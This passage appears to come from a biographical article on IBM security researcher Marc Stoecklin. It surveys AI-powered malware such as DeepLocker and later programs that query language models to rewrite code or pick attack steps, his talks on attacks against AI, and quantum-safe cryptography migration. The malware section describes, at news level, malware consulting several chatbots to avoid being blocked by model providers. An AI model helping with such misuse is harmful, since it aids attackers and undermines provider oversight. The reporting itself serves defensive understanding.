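No public evidence shows that the forecast for 2020 or 2021 came true. In November 2025, Google's researchers announced what they called the first known case of hackers using AI-powered malware in a real attack (Axios, *AI-powered malware is here*, 2025). That was seven years after the Black Hat talk, and the malware worked differently from DeepLocker.

While running, the newer malware sends requests to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which writes code or helps choose the malware's next action. DeepLocker contained a much smaller neural network, which it used for concealment. The table compares DeepLocker with four later programs.

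| Program | Reported | What the AI does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLocker | 2018 | Recognizes the target and unlocks the hidden malware | Research prototype |
| PROMPTFLUX | 2025 | Rewrites the malware's code every hour | Found by Google |
| PROMPTSTEAL | 2025 | Answers the malware's requests during an attack | Used by APT28, a hacking group linked to Russia |
| PromptLock | 2025 | Writes attack code suited to each victim's computer | Research prototype |
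| CLOSEDQUORUM | 2026 | Four language models help choose the next action | Found by researchers |

SiliconANGLE (2025), the source for the descriptions of PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, also listed PromptLock among the malware families Google had identified. However, *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) identifies PromptLock as a prototype called Ransomware 3.0, so the news report had included a demonstration alongside real attacks, as had also happened with DeepLocker.

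When malware depends on an outside model, the company running the model can see its requests and block them, a weakness DeepLocker doesn't have. CLOSEDQUORUM reduces that risk by consulting DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini, so it can keep working if one service is unavailable, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026).

Most criminal use of AI appears to be more ordinary. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that AI had made attackers more productive at researching victims, deceiving people and developing malware. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analyzed records of what attackers had typed into AI tools on their own computers. The tools included Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, coding assistants that ordinary programmers use.

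Faster development has not necessarily produced more successful malware. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples linked to AI. Only 12, or 3 percent, had reached computers in real use, according to Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*. Unit 42's own report, by McBroom (2026), *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, credits existing behavior-based detection with stopping code written by AI. G DATA had made a similar argument in 2018. However, Palo Alto Networks sells such detection, and the count excludes undetected malware.

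Attackers' use of AI is still growing. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that "agentic" activity, in which AI systems carry out a series of steps themselves, had crossed a significant threshold. Stoecklin was therefore right that attackers would adopt publicly available AI, although they took longer than he expected.

No public report seems to describe a real attack that hid its target inside a neural network. In a December 2025 lecture at a Swiss university, *AI-driven Cybersecurity and Strategic Defense*, Würsch (2025) still presented DeepLocker as a proof of concept. An undiscovered case is possible, since the method is designed to avoid discovery. But a successful attack would normally leave a damaged computer and a suspicious application for investigators to examine, so eight years without a known example suggests that the technique is rare or unused. The most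 likely reason is that attackers can hide well enough without it.

### "AI vs. AI"

Soon after the talk, Stoecklin told Forbes that "things are going to be AI vs. AI in the future". Biometric Update repeated the remark in *IBM researchers develop biometric malware to prepare for AI vs. AI future*. In 2021 he gave a talk called "AI vs. AI" with his IBM colleagues Ian Molloy and Josyula Rao.

Rao had used the same phrase at an earlier workshop, summarized in the National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies*. He offered DeepLocker as an example of attacks he expected to become more common in the near future. He also described security and AI as a "dual problem", since defenders can use AI to protect computers but also have to protect the AI. He showed a picture of an ostrich that image recognition systems had labeled as a shoe shop, a vacuum and a safe.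 An attacker who can cause such errors deliberately could get malware past a detector that relies on AI.

Stoecklin presented a similar scheme at a Swiss security conference in November 2021. Stoecklin (2021) divided the subject into four parts on a slide in *AI and Security* headed "A Love and Hate Story". Attackers can use AI to strengthen and automate their attacks, or they can trick, steal or manipulate the AI that others use. Defenders can use AI to stop attacks, and they can make their own AI harder to fool.

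Most of the presentation was about defense, especially the investigation of alerts, which he saw as a bottleneck. Security teams had too many alerts and tools, and too few qualified people. He proposed that software do the early work of an investigation. Starting from one alert, it would identify the user and computer involved, trace related programs and files, and add what was known about similar attacks. The result would be a graph of connected evidence, as in the group's earlier threat hunting research. His team was also training neural networks on such graphs to sort alerts as an analyst would, closing them as false alarms or escalating them.

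He was cautious about how well this would work, citing concerns about the quality, quantity and detail of the data, as well as precision, upkeep, privacy and whether people could understand the results. He had already raised the need for understandable results in his thesis. He also recommended IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which developers can use to test whether an attacker could fool a model, corrupt its training data, copy it or extract private information from it.

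In 2022, EPFL still described his work as defensive. In *I love working with people and technology*, Petersen (2022) introduced him as the head of IBM's research on AI for cybersecurity operations, with a focus on automated threat management.

Stoecklin's published warnings are about criminals and states that use AI in attacks or attack AI systems. He does not appear to have commented publicly on wider AI risks, such as people losing control of advanced AI.

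## Head of security research in Zurich and quantum-safe cryptography

According to EPFL, Stoecklin has headed security research at IBM's Zurich laboratory since 2019, but the newest sources list him in a different post. *IBM advances quantum-safe security as US officials call for faster action* (Brodsky, 2026), dated December 3, 2026, calls him Head of IBM Quantum Safe at IBM Software. Quantum Safe is IBM's technology for finding and replacing encryption that a future quantum computer could break. Four days later, IBM (2026) announced an online event on the subject and listed him under IBM Software.

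Neither source gives a date for the change or indicates whether he kept the Zurich post. EPFL still described him as head of security research in November 2025, and an undated IBM Research staff page lists him as department head for security. He seems to have moved from research to the software business between November 2025 and December 2026, though he may hold both posts.

Accounts of his earlier duties also differ. In 2022, Petersen described him as head of research on AI for cybersecurity operations, a narrower post than head of all security research. Both descriptions could be true, since a department head may also run one of the department's programs, and his talks at the time were about AI for security operations. Alternatively, his responsibilities may have grown after 2022, and EPFL's later biography may simplify the history.

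EPFL says that he leads IBM Research's strategy for quantum-safe cryptography. IBM says in a webinar announcement, *Secure the post-quantum future*, that he "co-leads" it, but does not name the other leader. IBM's version is probably more accurate, because the company knows how it divides the work and has little reason to understate a speaker's role.

### Stoecklin and IBM's cryptographers

IBM describes Stoecklin's focus as methods and technologies for making complex computer systems and applications resistant to quantum attacks. In other words, he works on how organizations put post-quantum algorithms into use. IBM helped develop three of the first four post-quantum standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but there is no sign that Stoecklin designed any of their algorithms, and dblp listed no paper by him on them in May 2024.

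Michael Osborne's role is closer to the algorithms. He oversees cryptographic research at the Zurich laboratory, in the suburb of Rüschlikon, and his work includes algorithms that NIST selected, according to a Singapore International Cyber Week biography, *Speaker*. The division is not strict, because he also directs work on migration technology. The biography calls him chief technology officer of IBM Quantum Safe. By December 2026, IBM listed him as its lead for quantum-safe cryptography in the office of the chief information security officer, which handles the company's own security.

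Stoecklin also worked with IBM cryptographers on a 2021 paper about IBM's Digital Health Pass, a system that let people prove their health status, such as a vaccination or a negative COVID-19 test, without handing over their medical records. In June 2024, IBM received a US patent called "Blockchain based verifiability of user status", with Stoecklin and the cryptographer Elli Androulaki among the inventors. Judging by its title, it covers a related idea.

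### An award and a lecture at EPFL

In October 2024, Stoecklin received one of that year's four EPFL Alumni Awards, which honor graduates for distinguished careers. EPFL Alumni (2024) cited his work on AI-based security technologies and his role in quantum-safe cryptography, but no particular discovery.

He returned to the campus on November 3, 2025, to give a public lecture, "Quantum Readiness at Global Scale". According to the abstract, now that standards for the algorithms exist, the main difficulty is migration, an "unprecedented technical and logistical challenge" that involves governments, whole industries and systems built over decades. EPFL Alumni added in its report on the evening, *Campus Lecture* (2025), that the transition has to happen quickly.

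### What a quantum computer would break

Most secure connections on the internet begin with public-key cryptography. A website publishes one key and keeps a related key secret. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message or check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt or sign. In RSA, one of the two most common systems, the public key contains a number N, the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the secret key.

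In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could find them. The method starts with a number a that has no factor in common with N. If you divide a, a², a³ and so on by N, the remainders eventually repeat, with some period r. When r is even,

aʳ − 1 = (aʳᐟ² − 1)(aʳᐟ² + 1)

is a multiple of N, and the two brackets usually contain one prime each. Finding a common factor of two numbers is easy, so anyone who knows r can extract the primes.

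For example, take N = 15 and a = 7. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then repeat, so r is 4. Since 7² is 49, the brackets are 48 and 50. The largest common factor of 48 and 15 is 3, and of 50 and 15 is 5.

Real RSA keys often have 2,048 bits, which makes the period far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer could hold many powers of *a* in one combined quantum state and find the period with a quantum version of the Fourier transform. Stoecklin's team had used the ordinary version to find the regular intervals at which malware contacted its control servers. A variant of Shor's method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common system.

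Encryption in which both sides already share a key, such as AES, has no comparable weakness. The best general quantum attack roughly halves the effective key length, so a 256-bit key remains strong. But the two sides often use public-key cryptography to agree on that key.

The replacements avoid calculations with a hidden period. ML-KEM, the new standard for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, the main one for signatures, are both based on a problem called learning with errors. The public key contains a table of random numbers A and a list

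b = A·s + e (mod q),

where s is secret, e is a list of small random errors, and "mod q" means that only remainders after division by q count. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would recover s. With them, the task amounts to finding a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions, and nobody knows a practical method for the sizes in use.

The designers built A from structured blocks of size n = 256 to keep the keys small. Stronger versions of the standards use more blocks of the same size.

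Few organizations have switched completely to post-quantum cryptography. Ferry (2026) reports in *Post-Quantum Cryptography After Anthropic and the NSA* that, of the private keys the security company GitGuardian observed in November 2026, 55 percent were RSA, 45 percent were elliptic-curve and less than 1 percent were post-quantum. The keys are not a random sample, and the figures understate the use of ML-KEM in web connections, where browsers and servers create temporary keys that nobody stores.

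### Why data recorded now is at risk

No existing quantum computer can break these systems. Das and Kumar of IBM expect in *The post-quantum countdown has begun* (2026) that one will be able to by the early 2030s. IBM sells both quantum computers and protection against them, so it has a commercial interest in that forecast. Part of the risk exists whatever the date, because an eavesdropper can record an encrypted connection today, including the exchange that set up its key, and decrypt it once a suitable machine exists. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later".

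Suppose a hospital sends a patient's record in 2026 and has to keep it confidential until 2046. If a quantum computer can break the encryption in 2033, anyone who copied the transmission can read the record 13 years too early. Switching to new encryption in 2030 would protect later transmissions but not the stolen copy. Waiting until 2030 to switch would do no harm for data that loses its value within a week.

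Replacing signatures is a little less urgent, because a forger needs a quantum computer at the time of the forgery. The exception is equipment that stays in service for decades and can't be updated to check a new kind of signature. US deadlines reflect this difference. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that a June 2026 executive order requires the most important systems to switch to post-quantum methods for keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031. Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish.

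### How an organization migrates

The first step is to find out where the organization uses cryptography. It may be in programs the organization wrote, purchased software, network equipment or certificates that identify machines to one another. Scanning tools can produce a cryptographic bill of materials, a list of the cryptographic components in each application. Dobler (2026), in *IBM bringt Werkzeuge für quantensichere Verschlüsselung*, reported that IBM's tool produced more than 3,900 findings in the company's own code.

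Stoecklin told Brodsky that two of the biggest obstacles for software are working out which algorithms applications use and whether suppliers can support the new standards. A scan helps with the first, but an organization has little control over the second. A bank, for example, cannot change a payment connection until the company at the other end is ready.

The organization then ranks its systems by risk. A system moves up the list if it holds valuable data, outsiders can reach it, or its data has to stay secret for many years. IBM is starting with sensitive information that travels across networks, which an eavesdropper could already be recording. IBM (2025) advised companies to stop adding systems with outdated cryptography, so that the list doesn't grow while they work through it.

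Replacement follows "in waves driven by risks and availability", as Stoecklin put it. During the transition, many systems use a hybrid method that combines a secret agreed by a conventional method with one agreed by a post-quantum method, so an attacker has to break both. Hardware is harder to change than software, and some devices will need replacing.

The last requirement is the ability to change algorithms again, which specialists call cryptographic agility. Programmers can keep the choice of algorithm out of the application's code. On IBM's z/OS mainframe system, for example, administrators can make many changes to network encryption through a central policy, without rewriting each program. But a system that supports several algorithms gives an attacker a chance to push it toward the weakest, so administrators have to switch off old methods as well as add new ones.

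IBM began systematically migrating its own systems in 2024. In a roadmap announced on December 1, 2026, it said it aims to be resilient against "the most relevant quantum risks" by 2029. This is less demanding than replacing all of its vulnerable cryptography by then, and it leaves IBM to decide which risks are most relevant.

### The cryptography findings of late 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, developed with unreleased versions of its Claude models. An outside panel of cryptographers assessed it the same day in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack shows that enlarging the blocks adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed. For a fixed number of blocks, its running time grows only as n raised to a multiple of log n. But at the standard block size, even the weakest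 versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would require far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and older attacks require less computation. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers. The panel expects better versions of the attack soon, but does not know whether they will threaten the standards. It recommended continuing the migration, because a much smaller quantum computer would break the systems being replaced. The table also draws on Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

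| Scheme | Use | Shor's method on a large quantum computer | Anthropic's lattice attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, elliptic curves | Keys and signatures | Breaks it | Does not apply |
| ML-KEM | Keys | Does not apply | Impractical at standard sizes |
| ML-DSA | Signatures | Does not apply | Impractical at standard sizes |
| FN-DSA | Signatures | Does not apply | May apply in theory, but does not break it |
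| SLH-DSA | Signatures, without lattices | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing a different discovery. AI companies had told the government about weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. Neither the agency nor the companies have named the affected schemes. Anthropic and OpenAI said on December 5 that they had found the weaknesses separately, that NIST's post-quantum standards were not affected and that there was no immediate threat to the public. They nevertheless brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

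IBM (2026) endorsed the NSA's call on December 3 and scheduled Stoecklin to speak about migration at its online event on December 9. He had earlier warned about AI-powered malware and attacks on AI systems, whereas these findings concern the mathematics of encryption. They strengthen the case for hybrids and agility, since organizations are leaving older schemes with an undisclosed weakness for newer ones whose long-term security is now less certain. IBM has a commercial interest in this advice, but the outside cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's attack also recommended systems that can change algorithms quickly.
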